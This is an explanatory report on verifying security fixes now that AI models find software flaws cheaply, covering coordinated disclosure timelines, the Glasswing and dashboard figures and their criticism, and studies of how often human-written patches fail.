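# Checking security fixes when AI makes software flaws cheap to find

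## What has to happen between finding a flaw and being rid of it?

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use to do something the program should not allow, such as reading another person's files or running code on another person's machine. The usual remedy is a patch, or fix, which changes the code to remove the mistake. Installing the update is the last step in a process that involves several organisations and can take months. Someone has to find the flaw, convince the right people that it exists, write the change, check it, publish it, carry it into older versions of the software and get it onto the machines where the software runs.

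AI has sharply raised the number of flaws found. Silvanovich's *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) reports that Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, now finds several a week in products where it once found a few a year. More findings call for more fixes, and someone has to check that each fix works.

### From discovery to update

Suppose dozens of applications rely on a small open-source library to read photo files. A photo file can include a caption, preceded by the caption's length in bytes. The library reserves 256 bytes of memory for the caption, then copies in the number of bytes given in the file without checking that they fit. If that number is 300, the library writes 44 bytes past the reserved memory, overwriting whatever the application keeps there. A skilled attacker may be able to use this to take control of the machine that opens the photo.

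Whoever notices the missing check must first confirm that it matters. The usual evidence is a proof of concept (PoC), an input or small program that triggers the flaw. Here, it would be a photo with a 300-byte caption that crashes the library. *Security bugs*, a page of the documentation for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, requires a PoC with every security report because the developers must be able to reproduce a problem before they can consider a fix effective. A PoC can also mislead. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which looks after open-source projects such as Kubernetes, has seen reports in which the PoC attacks a copy of some of the project's code instead of the project itself. For the photo library, the equivalent would be a test that calls the caption routine directly with a length that no real photo file could specify.

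Once the finder has the evidence, they write privately to the maintainers, the people responsible for the library, because a public message would also inform attackers. In open source, maintainers are often volunteers. Reporting a flaw privately and publishing it after a fix or an agreed deadline is called coordinated disclosure. In *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in the US, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain advise software makers to publish an address for reports, reply within about two or three business days, and promise not to take researchers to court for work in good faith. If nobody replies, a national coordinator can step in.

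The maintainers then triage the report, which means deciding whether the flaw is real, new and serious. Many reports go no further. The kernel developers receive a good number of reports about bugs they have already fixed, and most of what reaches their security team turns out to be ordinary bugs. CNCF gives the example of a report that a program lets an administrator do privileged things, which is not a vulnerability if only an administrator can run the program. Working out that a report is invalid can still take hours or days. CNCF wants a report to contain a clear explanation, a PoC and a severity rating before it goes to whoever will write the fix.

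Around this point the flaw usually receives a CVE number, its identifier in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Software makers, foundations, researchers and others can qualify to issue the numbers. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the issuer should assign a number to the vulnerability, not to its fix, and should do so whether or not a fix exists. Products that share the faulty code share the number, so the photo library and its dozens of applications would have a single number. If a fix proves incomplete, the issuer may treat what remains as a new vulnerability with a new number or keep using the old one, so counting CVE numbers is a poor way to learn how often fixes fail.

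Next, somebody writes the patch. CNCF's principle is that whoever owns the code is responsible for the fix, even when the finder or an AI model supplies a draft. The kernel developers welcome a tested draft even if it turns out to be the wrong fix, because it helps them understand the bug. Colleagues then read the change and run the project's tests. CISA also recommends sending the patch back to the finder for validation and searching the product for other mistakes of the same kind. Secrecy makes this checking harder. The kernel developers prefer to handle most bugs in public because, they say, a small closed group is more likely to overlook valid uses of the code and can do less testing.

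The maintainers release the corrected version, ideally with an advisory that tells users what was wrong and what to install. Distributors and product makers ship copies of this "upstream" project, and many of those copies are old. Debian, a Linux distribution that bundles thousands of upstream projects, promises that a stable release will change as little as possible, because any change might break somebody's system. Its security team therefore backports fixes, carrying the few relevant lines from the newest code into the older version that Debian ships. The team assesses the impact, prepares and tests the fix, builds the package for every kind of processor that Debian supports, and publishes an advisory. Representatives of the large distributions also share a private mailing list, where they prepare fixes before a flaw becomes public. In a talk reported in *Understanding Debian's security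 processes* (Brockmeier, 2025), the Debian developer Samuel Henrique explained that a fix for a less severe flaw may wait up to two months for the next scheduled update, and that Debian sometimes leaves a flaw in place because the repair is riskier than the flaw.

Whoever runs the software has to complete the last step. According to Souppaya and Scarfone (2022), in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, written for the US standards institute NIST, an organisation has to obtain the patch, confirm that it is authentic, perhaps test it, install it, restart whatever needs restarting and confirm that the patch has taken effect. Silvanovich calls the time between a fix's release and its installation the "patch gap". An earlier delay, the "upstream gap", falls between the upstream fix and its arrival in downstream products. Project Zero had found that this gap considerably lengthens the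 life of a flaw, as CyberScoop reported. In July 2025 Willis (2025) announced a trial to make the delay visible, in which Project Zero would publish the name of the supplier, the product and the dates about a week after each report.

### How long a flaw stays secret

In coordinated disclosure, the finder keeps the flaw private to give the maintainers time to fix it, and sets a publication date so that they cannot put off the fix indefinitely. The customary period is 90 days. From 2021 Project Zero added 30 days for users to install the patch. Under the later wording of the notice that Project Zero (2019) attached to its reports, the details became public 30 days after the fix if the supplier released one within the 90 days, and otherwise at the deadline.

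Keeping a flaw secret until it is fixed works only if nobody else finds it in the meantime. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, gave up that assumption because different models can increasingly find the same flaws, and it sees more of these rediscoveries as models improve. The kernel developers have gone further and tell anyone who found a bug with AI help to treat it as already public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. CISA also points out an older problem with long secrecy: a secret is more likely to leak when more people know it.

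In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic both shortened their disclosure deadlines, Project Zero in stages. The table compares their deadlines with the kernel developers' much shorter one. Anthropic's full terms are in *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

| Who sets the deadline | When the clock starts | When details or fix become public | Main exceptions |
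|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | Report to the supplier | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | Flaws already under attack or already public; supplier's request |
| Anthropic, for reports from 1 January 2027 | Report to the supplier or maintainer | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 for the rest, or sooner if a patch comes out; full technical details generally 30 days after the patch | 7 days if attackers already use the flaw; 14 more days on request if a fix is on its way |
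| Linux kernel developers | Start of the release process, once a robust fix exists | Up to 7 days, exceptionally 14 | Fixes for publicly known bugs go out at once |

The kernel's seven days cover only the logistics of a release, since the fix already exists, so they are less harsh than they look beside the other rows. The shorter limits on the whole repair are the contentious ones. Suppliers told Project Zero that a sudden cut would expose unrepaired flaws to attackers. They also expected it to push minor bugs with a deadline ahead of worse bugs without one, and to lead some suppliers to stop trying, so Project Zero chose a gradual schedule. Anthropic accepts that some repairs will not fit its limits, for instance in critical infrastructure or where the mistake lies in a technical standard, and says it will agree on separate dates for those.

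Project Zero's second change matters more for checking fixes. The publication date for a flaw's details used to depend on whether the supplier had fixed it. Now every report becomes public when its time runs out, whether or not the flaw is fixed. Silvanovich writes that the question of whether a bug was fixed had always been "challenging and somewhat unresolved", and that the team often had to go back to a supplier several times over a single bug before they agreed. The team will still track whether bugs are fixed and say so when they are not. Part of the difficulty in judging this is that "fixed" can mean several things.

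### What it takes to call a flaw fixed

Verifying a fix means answering four questions:

1. Does the known attack fail?
2. Is the root cause gone?
3. Does intended behaviour survive?
4. Does the fix reach the versions people run?

In the photo library, the known attack is the photo with the 300-byte caption. The tester opens it with the old library to confirm that it causes a crash, then with the patched library to confirm that it no longer does. The first run is necessary because a photo that never crashed the tester's copy of the old library would also pass the second. A machine can do this check quickly, but a worthless patch can easily pass it by rejecting only captions of exactly 300 bytes, and an attacker could then send a 301-byte caption instead.

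The root cause is the underlying mistake, not the crash it produces. Here, the library relies on a number that a stranger wrote into a file, without checking it. Say the maintainer adds a sensible-looking line that refuses any caption longer than 256 bytes. The library now rejects the photo with the 300-byte caption, and any photo with a longer one. But the library, like much older code, marks the end of a text with an extra zero byte, so a caption of exactly 256 bytes still writes one byte too far. The patch is therefore an incomplete fix, which blocks some routes to the flaw and leaves others open. Meanwhile, another routine, which reads the photographer's name, copies text in the same careless way. Whether that is part of the same flaw or a second one is a matter of judgement. The test under the CVE rules is whether each can be repaired independently of the other. Project Zero's researchers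 have had to make similar decisions about incomplete fixes. Until 2020 they sometimes filed one as a new flaw and sometimes added it to the old report, as Security Magazine reported; after that they always added it to the old report, with no new deadline. The label makes no difference to an attacker, so CISA's advice to look for the whole class of mistake is sound.

A patch that threw away every caption would remove the flaw but ruin the library for anyone who needs captions. Regressions, in which a change breaks something that used to work, are usually less obvious. Suppose the maintainer cuts long captions to 255 bytes instead of refusing the photo. A Japanese character usually takes up three bytes, so the cut may fall in the middle of one and cause another application to fail on the broken text. A maintainer who tests only English captions will miss this. Sometimes the loss is deliberate.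 Henrique described upstream projects that fix a flaw in their support for a network protocol by removing that support, which may be reasonable for them but unacceptable to Debian users who depend on the protocol. Installing a patch can also alter existing security settings, Souppaya and Scarfone warn, and so open a new hole while closing the old one. A clean fix closes every known route to the flaw, adds no new flaw and leaves intended behaviour unchanged.

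The fourth question is whether the fix reaches every copy of the library in use. Suppose the upstream project repairs the library in version 5, while Debian ships version 4 in its current release and version 3 in the one before. Version 3 sets aside only 128 bytes for a caption. If someone copies the new check into it unchanged, the code compiles and the photo with the 300-byte caption no longer causes an overflow, but a 200-byte caption still does. Debian therefore has to ask the other three questions again for each version that gets a backport. Some applications also include their own copy of the library, which an update to Debian's copy doesn't change. And a server that loaded the old library last month may keep using it until someone restarts the server.

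Version numbers are little help in checking whether a flaw has been fixed. Debian's repaired version 4 is still labelled version 4, so a scanner that compares version numbers with the upstream advisory will raise a false alarm. Henrique estimated that roughly 20% of the CVEs reported in Debian's container images (ready-made software bundles) are false positives for a different reason: the faulty code is in the source package but not in the program built from it.

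The four questions also help with remedies that are not patches, where "fixed" or "not fixed" would leave out most of what a user wants to know. Silvanovich notes that suppliers are experimenting with measures such as temporarily disabling the affected part of a program. If the photo applications stopped reading captions for a week, the known attack would fail and protection might reach users quickly. But the missing check would still be there, and users would complain about losing captions.

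### A real flaw is easier to show than a working fix

Verifying a fix is a separate job from verifying a report. A single working proof of concept can show that a reported flaw is real, but no number of failed attacks can quite show that a fix has closed every route to it, because the next attack might succeed. The two jobs also need different knowledge. A competent outsider can often confirm a crash in the photo library, but judging the patch takes someone who knows how the code is used, including with Japanese captions.

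Figures on AI-discovered flaws make it easy to confuse checking a report with checking a fix. Anthropic (2026) has a public dashboard that tracks the flaws Claude has found in open-source software. Its "true positive rate" is the share of the findings reviewed by outside security firms that those firms confirmed as real. "Patched upstream" means that a patch landed after the report went out, so the photo library's patch would count despite its one-byte gap. Neither figure shows that anyone has verified the repairs, though a reader who sees a high true positive rate next to a long list of patched projects could easily think so. The word "verify" adds to the confusion, because Souppaya and Scarfone use it to mean confirming that a patch is installed and has taken effect, whatever its quality.

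The proof of concept is probably the main reason people treat the two jobs as one. The photo that convinced the maintainers the flaw was real is also the file they use to test the patch, and when it no longer crashes the library, the matter feels closed. But they have answered only the first of the four questions, the easiest one.

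## Has the limit moved from finding flaws to fixing them?

Anthropic says the limit has moved. In April 2026 the company started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations that build essential software access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic kept from the general public because of its skill at hacking. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), a 22 May update with the first results, Anthropic wrote that progress on software security used to depend on how quickly people could find flaws and now depends on how quickly they can "verify, disclose, and patch" them.

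Anthropic uses "verify" to mean confirming that a reported flaw is real, so its sentence doesn't cover checking fixes. There is good evidence that finding flaws has become cheap, but the evidence about which later step now causes the delay is much weaker, and people who have studied the same figures disagree about them.

### Finding flaws became cheap

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, offers the clearest before-and-after comparison. Early in 2026 it searched the browser's code with Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, and fixed 22 security bugs in version 148 as a result. It then tried an early copy of Mythos Preview, and version 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) called that an extraordinary number in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*. The newer model increased how many bugs a team could find in a few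 weeks, but Mozilla said it had seen none that an elite human researcher could not have found, according to TNW's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*.

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, including 400 of high or critical severity. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. In the first month, the Glasswing partners together found more than 10,000 high- and critical-severity flaws, and several told Anthropic they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before.

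Other companies' models can do this too. OpenAI has a comparable programme called Daybreak. Palo Alto Networks, a maker of firewalls, tried models from both companies and said the models did a year's worth of penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) in under three weeks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes this test in its review *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). At Google, Project Zero's jump from a few flaws a year to several a week in some products is further evidence of the same ability.

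Benchmark scores also rose steeply, though they measure something narrower. On CyberGym, an academic test, models went from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). CyberGym tests whether a model can write a proof of concept for a flaw that somebody else found, although Anthropic describes it as a test of finding vulnerabilities. The model gets a description of one of 1,507 old flaws and has to write an input that crashes the original program but not the repaired version. Epoch AI considers the test essentially saturated, meaning the best models have little room left to improve on it.

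Skill at writing proofs of concept still matters because it makes reports easier to confirm. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, said that reports with a working attack are "basically job done for an engineer", who can verify them at once. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's reports were as good as those his project gets from people, and sometimes better, whereas AI reports about 18 months earlier had been "appalling".

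Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* puts the cost of finding a flaw worth acting on at a few thousand dollars, with no guarantee that the flaw will prove serious. That is a trivial expense for a large software company but a significant one for a volunteer project.

Epoch AI counted new high- or critical-severity CVEs (publicly catalogued security flaws) from 21 large organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and the Linux project. The June 2026 count was more than three and a half times that of the busiest month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Epoch AI warns that some of the rise may come from a surge of interest in looking for bugs rather than from better tools.

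### Doubts about Mythos

Two months into the project, Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, rejected the common belief that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, calling it "just not true", and wrote that something about the data looked "fishy". He offered no measurements of his own, and his main complaint was that Anthropic had released too few details for anyone else to judge.

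Epoch AI looked for measurements and found a clear jump in the ability to turn a known flaw into a working attack, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. For finding flaws, it could not separate the effect of a better model from that of a bigger budget, because Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Older systems were also better than the announcement implied. Two months before Glasswing, Anthropic told Axios (*Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws*, 2026) that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting. The startup AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to show off Mythos Preview. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because recognising a flaw in code that somebody has picked out is easier than finding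 it among millions of lines.

Curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, is a harder test because its maintainers had already run several AI scanners on its code. Mythos Preview produced five findings, one of which was a real but minor vulnerability. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than the earlier tools.

Most of these objections concern whether Mythos Preview is special. If older and smaller models can find many of the same flaws, then discovery became cheap earlier, and for more people, than Anthropic's announcement suggested. Only the budget objection challenges the claim that flaws have become cheaper to find, since the number found could rise with spending while the cost of each stayed the same. Mozilla's tenfold increase in two releases makes higher spending unlikely to be the whole explanation, but nobody has published a fixed-budget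 test of discovery that could settle the question.

### What happened to 37,966 candidates

Besides the work of its partners, Anthropic has searched open-source software itself, starting with more than 1,000 projects, and its dashboard shows what happened to the results. A "candidate" is any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone has checked it. Six outside security firms reproduce candidates, judge their severity and write reports for maintainers. Anthropic also sends some findings straight to maintainers without this check. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, pointed out to fellow security engineers that "disclosed" means a report has gone to the maintainers, not that the flaw is public.

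The table compares the dashboard on 22 May with the dashboard on 2 November. Help Net Security reported most of the May figures. The May split between checked and unchecked reports comes from *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026), an analysis for VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities and attacks on them.

| Step | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
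| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 (8.3% of candidates) | 6,376 (16.8% of candidates) |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8% of reviewed) | 6,009 (94.2% of reviewed) |
| Reported after review | 467 (27.1% of confirmed) | 1,862 (31.0% of confirmed) |
| Reported without review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 (90.9% of reports) | 3,635 (71.5% of reports) |
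| Patched upstream | 97 (6.1% of reports) | 629 (12.4% of reports) |

Only 31% of the 6,009 flaws that the firms confirmed had been reported through them. Dividing the 5,087 reports to maintainers by 6,009 would wrongly put the share of confirmed flaws reported at 85%, because most of those reports skipped the review. Not all of the other 4,147 confirmed flaws are waiting to be reported, since Anthropic counts a finding as confirmed even if it duplicates another or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it. However, Anthropic says it has many confirmed flaws that it has not reported for lack of capacity.

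In the 164 days between the two dates, Claude added about 91 candidates a day, the firms reviewed about 27 a day, and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, the firms would need more than three years to review the 31,590 candidates they had not yet reached, even if Claude found nothing new. Some of the growth may come from a change in what Anthropic counts, since the May figures covered only Mythos Preview and the November ones include other Claude models. Patches did grow faster than reports, more than sixfold compared with a little over threefold, as one would expect once maintainers had had more time to fix the older reports.

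The high confirmation rate applies only to the candidates reviewed so far. Anthropic gives priority to those that look most serious, and in an analysis reported by Help Net Security, the software supply company Echo thinks the reviewed candidates were probably the strongest. If so, the firms would confirm a smaller share of the rest.

A maintainer may also have to work out how urgent a flaw is, even after an outside firm has confirmed it. Claude gave its top rating, critical, to a flaw in Temporal Server, a system for running long sequences of computing tasks. The maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10, because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential to use it. Claude often rates flaws higher than maintainers do. Among the findings that both had rated as of September, Claude put 91.5% in the high or critical range and maintainers put 51.3% there, according to Garrity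 (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. The outside firms agree with Claude far more often, giving exactly the same rating in 88% of 1,868 cases.

### Why VulnCheck counts only 217 fixes

Alongside the dashboard, Anthropic publishes a ledger with one entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. At first an entry shows only a date and a hash, a string of characters computed from the finding's details. When Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the company has not altered them. Anthropic adds the severity and status once it has sent the report, and the project's name only when the period of secrecy ends.

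VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity, counts 217 fixed flaws among Anthropic's 7,349 entries as of 2 November. That was 15 more than in early September, although Anthropic had added 4,613 entries. Over the same two months, withdrawn entries rose from 245 to 419 and duplicates from 2 to more than 1,650. In public records, Garrity counted 442 CVEs that Anthropic had helped find, about 0.5% of the 93,450 published so far in 2026. He knew of only two that attackers had used. He found it hard to read the numbers as "anything but damning".

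The ledger and the dashboard nearly agree on how many flaws were reported, but the ledger counts 217 of them as fixed and the dashboard counts 629. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives Garrity's breakdown of the ledger's entries: 4,866 reported and not marked as fixed, 217 fixed, 193 not yet reported, 419 withdrawn and 1,654 duplicates. The reported and fixed entries add up to 5,083, four short of the dashboard's 5,087 reports.

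Timing could explain part of the difference between the two counts. The dashboard counts a patch as soon as Anthropic learns that maintainers have released it, but the ledger omits a finding's details until the secrecy period ends. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic generally waited 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. If the ledger marks a flaw as fixed only when its details are published, recent patches would appear only on the dashboard.

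That cannot be the whole explanation, though. In early September the dashboard already showed 421 patches and the ledger 202 fixes. Eight weeks later, the 45 days had passed for all 421, but the ledger listed only 217 fixes. Either Anthropic extended the secrecy for many flaws, or it was slow to update the ledger, or the two records define a fix differently in a way its glossary does not explain. Anthropic had not replied to Poireault's request for comment when the article appeared. Until it explains the gap, outsiders can check only the 217 fixes in the ledger and must rely on the company for the figure of 629.

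The definitions do help explain the jump in duplicates, and they weaken Garrity's reading of it as a sign that other people found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic's findings sat in a queue. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a "duplicate" in the ledger is the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. If a finding repeats an issue that others already knew about, Anthropic marks it as withdrawn. The company says it discovered that many findings it had already reported were duplicates of this kind and stopped counting them. That would explain why the number of unreviewed reports fell from nearly 5,000 in early October to 3,225 in November. It also means that maintainers had probably received more than a thousand reports of bugs that Anthropic had already reported. The 18 cases by September in which a patch came out before Anthropic sent its report are better evidence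 that others found flaws first.

Garrity also asks how the true positive rate could rise from 90.8% to 94.2% while duplicates and withdrawals accumulated. Both could happen because the rate covers only findings that the outside firms reviewed, and it counts duplicates as real. So 94.2% is not the chance that a finding is new to the maintainer and worth fixing.

The 0.5% figure is the weakest part of the criticism. A CVE becomes public late in the process, often with the fix or after it. Anthropic's share of published CVEs would therefore be small if thousands of real flaws were still waiting to be confirmed or repaired, but also if Claude had found little of value. The partner companies can also publish flaws in their own products without crediting Anthropic. Garrity's total is more useful as a check on the ledger, because he counted about twice as many CVEs as the ledger has fixes. The comparison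 is loose, since a CVE can exist without a fix, but it suggests the ledger understates the repairs.

### Anthropic's reasons for the low number of patches

By May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- and critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic gave three reasons why the number wasn't higher. First, it was still early in the customary 90-day period. Second, Anthropic was probably missing some patches, because maintainers sometimes release a fix without an advisory and the company then has to search for it with Claude. Third, maintainers were already overworked. Several had told Anthropic so, and some had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

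The first reason, the 90-day window, no longer explains much. By 2 November every report in the May total was more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches belonged to those 1,596 reports, which is surely an overestimate, about 60% of the May reports would still have no recorded patch. Not all of these are waiting for repair, because Anthropic later withdrew some of its findings or marked them as duplicates.

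Missed patches remain plausible, and Garrity's CVE count gives some support for them. Overload is probably the most important reason but also the vaguest, because it could mean too many reports to read, too many repairs to write or too many changes to test.

Anthropic also said that high- and critical-severity flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, which sounds quick beside the other figures. That average can include only flaws that have been patched, so it doesn't show how long the rest will take. In May, the patched flaws were a small minority, perhaps the easiest to fix or the ones in the best-staffed projects.

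### Companies repair their own code faster

The bottleneck in fixing flaws is much less visible when the people who find them also own the code. Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities and fixed them in a single release. Palo Alto Networks shipped over five times as many patches as usual in one release, and Oracle reported finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic sells a tool, Claude Security, that scans a company's code and proposes repairs. In its first three weeks, customers used it with the publicly available model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. By comparison, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them since February.

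Anthropic's explanation is that companies were repairing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and go through coordinated disclosure. An engineer who finds a flaw in the company's own product doesn't have to persuade an outside maintainer or negotiate a disclosure deadline, and may already know whether the faulty code matters. Companies also pay people to do this work.

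The comparison has gaps. Anthropic does not say how many flaws the tool found, so the 2,100 could be most of them or a small fraction. It also does not say how severe the flaws were. A company can also pick the easy repairs first. The 2,100 are patches that customers applied, and there is no figure for how many worked.

Even so, these cases count against the simplest version of Anthropic's claim, that AI finds flaws quickly and people everywhere repair them slowly. If writing fixes were the main obstacle, Mozilla should have run into it too. The delay seems to depend heavily on whether someone with the time and knowledge to repair the code is responsible for it.

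### Which step is slow?

Before a report goes out, the limit is fairly clearly human triage. Anthropic calls it the "rate limiting step", and the 31,590 unreviewed candidates support that. Cloudflare had a similar experience with its own code. It says that deciding which bugs are real, which are exploitable and which need fixing now is one of the hardest parts of the work, and it has built several stages of checks to do it. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantage in finding flaws may be that it raises fewer false alarms and ranks the results better, which would save human time on triage. Anthropic's remedy, a service called OSS Scanner, sends unreviewed findings to projects that ask for them, which leaves maintainers to confirm them.

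The dashboard's numbers are much less informative about what happens after a report goes out. As of 2 November, maintainers had not responded to 1,452 of the 5,087 reports. They had responded to at least 3,006 others but, as far as Anthropic knew, had not released patches for them. A response could be a promise to look at the report next month, an objection that the flaw isn't real, or a message from a maintainer who is testing a finished repair. The dashboard does not distinguish between these responses or count patches that turned out to be incomplete.

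Sources place the limit at different steps. According to *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (Atlantic Council, 2026), there are more flaws than anyone can triage. The experts in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI* (Todd, 2026) say the bottleneck is remediation, which can mean anything from drafting a repair to installing it. In July, Echo asked more than 80 senior security leaders in the US about the biggest barrier to making their software supply safer, and 37% said they detect more vulnerabilities than they can remediate. Only 11% planned to spend next on more scanning. The survey is small, Echo sells software in this market, and the leaders' companies use software as well as make it.

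Which step is the limit matters for funding. In August Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of credits for open-source security. According to TNW (2026), its grants will go towards patching live vulnerabilities, automating scanning and patching, and redesigning software so that whole classes of attack stop working. Credits pay for the use of AI models, so they should help a good deal if maintainers are short of draft fixes, but much less if they are short of people who can judge whether a fix is right.

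The average project on Anthropic's dashboard has received seven or eight reports and released about one patch. If the photo library were such a project, its maintainers might have spent the summer finding out that five of its eight reports describe the same bug. They might have understood all eight in a day but struggled to write repairs that work in the older versions. Or they might have had eight AI-drafted repairs by the first evening and spent the months since then trying to establish which were safe to release. The dashboard would show eight reports and one patch in each case.

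## How often do security fixes written by people fail?

Security fixes written by people fail fairly often, so maintainers have reason to be careful about releasing them. The most useful estimate comes from *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017), which found that about 7% of security fixes in open-source software left part of the flaw open and about 5% broke something else. Both figures are probably too low, which matters when holding AI-written fixes to the same standard.

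### How Li and Paxson got their estimate

Li and Paxson started with the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), in which NIST supplements entries from the CVE catalogue with severity scores and links. Their December 2016 copy had 80,741 entries. They kept those that linked to a specific change in Git, the system most open-source projects use to record changes to their code. That gave them 4,080 fixes for 3,094 CVEs in 682 projects. The Linux kernel accounts for more than 900 of the CVEs, and most of the projects have only one.

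Li and Paxson treated a later fix for the same flaw as a sign that an earlier one had failed. NVD listed several changes within one project for 11.5% of the CVEs, but its analysts seldom revisit an entry after publishing it. So Li and Paxson also searched each project's history for changes whose description mentioned the CVE number or the identifier of the original fix. This raised the share to 22%, or 682 CVEs (coincidentally also the number of projects).

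Many of these were ordinary practice, since developers often split a repair into steps. Li and Paxson set aside 242 CVEs whose changes all came within 24 hours, then read the changes for a random 50 of the other 440. The original fix was incomplete in 26 of the 50 and caused a regression in 17, including four with both problems. The remaining 11 had only harmless additions such as documentation or tests. Scaling these counts up to the 440 and dividing by all 3,094 CVEs gives the 7% for incomplete fixes and the 5% for regressions. Counting the overlap only once, about 11% of all the CVEs had at least one of the two problems.

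Fifty cases is a small sample, so the share of incomplete fixes could be between about 5% and 9% by the usual statistical margin, even if Li and Paxson judged every case correctly.

The median time until the next change was 181.5 days for incomplete fixes and 33 days for regressions. The difference makes sense, since users complain when they lose a feature but usually don't know that a flaw is only partly fixed.

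### Why other studies give other rates

Other researchers have published figures from about 3% to over 40%. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) sampled repairs to four large operating systems. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026) is similar to Li and Paxson's study but covers eight times as many CVEs. At Google, Maddie Stone reviewed each year's "zero-days", flaws that attackers used before a fix was available. Her figures for two of those years are in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021) and *The ups and downs of 0-days* (2023).

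| Source | Cases | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Paxson | 3,094 CVEs in open-source projects, 2005–2016 | A later change completed the fix or repaired damage from it | About 7% incomplete, about 5% regressive |
| Yin and colleagues | Sampled fixes for bugs of all kinds, found after release, in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial system | The fix was wrong and affected users | At least 14.8% to 24.4% |
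| Qi and colleagues | 25,113 CVEs with open-source patches, up to May 2025 | NVD lists several patches, and an early one was defective | 2.6% incomplete, 0.5% introduced a bug |
| Stone, for 2020 | 24 zero-days | Close relation to a publicly known flaw | 25% |
| Stone, for 2022 | 41 zero-days | Variant of a flaw that someone had already reported | 41% |

Qi and colleagues' figures are low mostly because they counted only what NVD records. They classified by hand all 1,646 CVEs for which NVD listed several patches, so they had no sampling error, but Li and Paxson's search of project histories had shown that NVD misses nearly half of the CVEs with follow-up changes. Doubling the 2.6% as a crude correction gives about 5%, near the bottom of Li and Paxson's margin. In about half of the 1,646 cases, developers had written several patches because the same repair had to go into different branches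 or projects, so the raw count should not be read as a count of failed fixes.

*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* counted bugs of every kind, so its higher rates don't carry over directly to security. Operating systems are also hard to repair because they do many things at once. A "concurrency" bug appears only when two of those things happen in a particular order, and 39% of the fixes for such bugs were wrong. The paper does include damage to the users of a commercial product, which the studies of open-source CVEs leave out. Li and Paxson thought these numbers couldn't show whether security fixes are more or less risky than others, because their own method undercounts failures.

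The measured failure rate also depends on how long researchers wait for failures to appear. Li and Paxson's CVEs cluster towards the end of their period, and half of the incomplete fixes in their sample took more than six months to correct, so many failures from 2016 would not yet have shown up. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers 26 incomplete fixes in the Linux kernel. Developers corrected most of them within 50 to 200 days, but one, a mistake in a variable's name, lasted 1,564 days.

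### Flaws that attackers came back to

Stone measured the share of flaws used by attackers that resembled already known flaws, whereas the other researchers measured the share of fixes that went wrong. Suppose developers release 10,000 fixes in a year and 700 are incomplete. If attackers used 17 of those 700, along with 24 unrelated flaws, 41% of the year's zero-days would be variants although only 7% of the fixes had failed. If developers halved their failures to 350, attackers might still find 17 to use, which would leave the share of variants at 41%.

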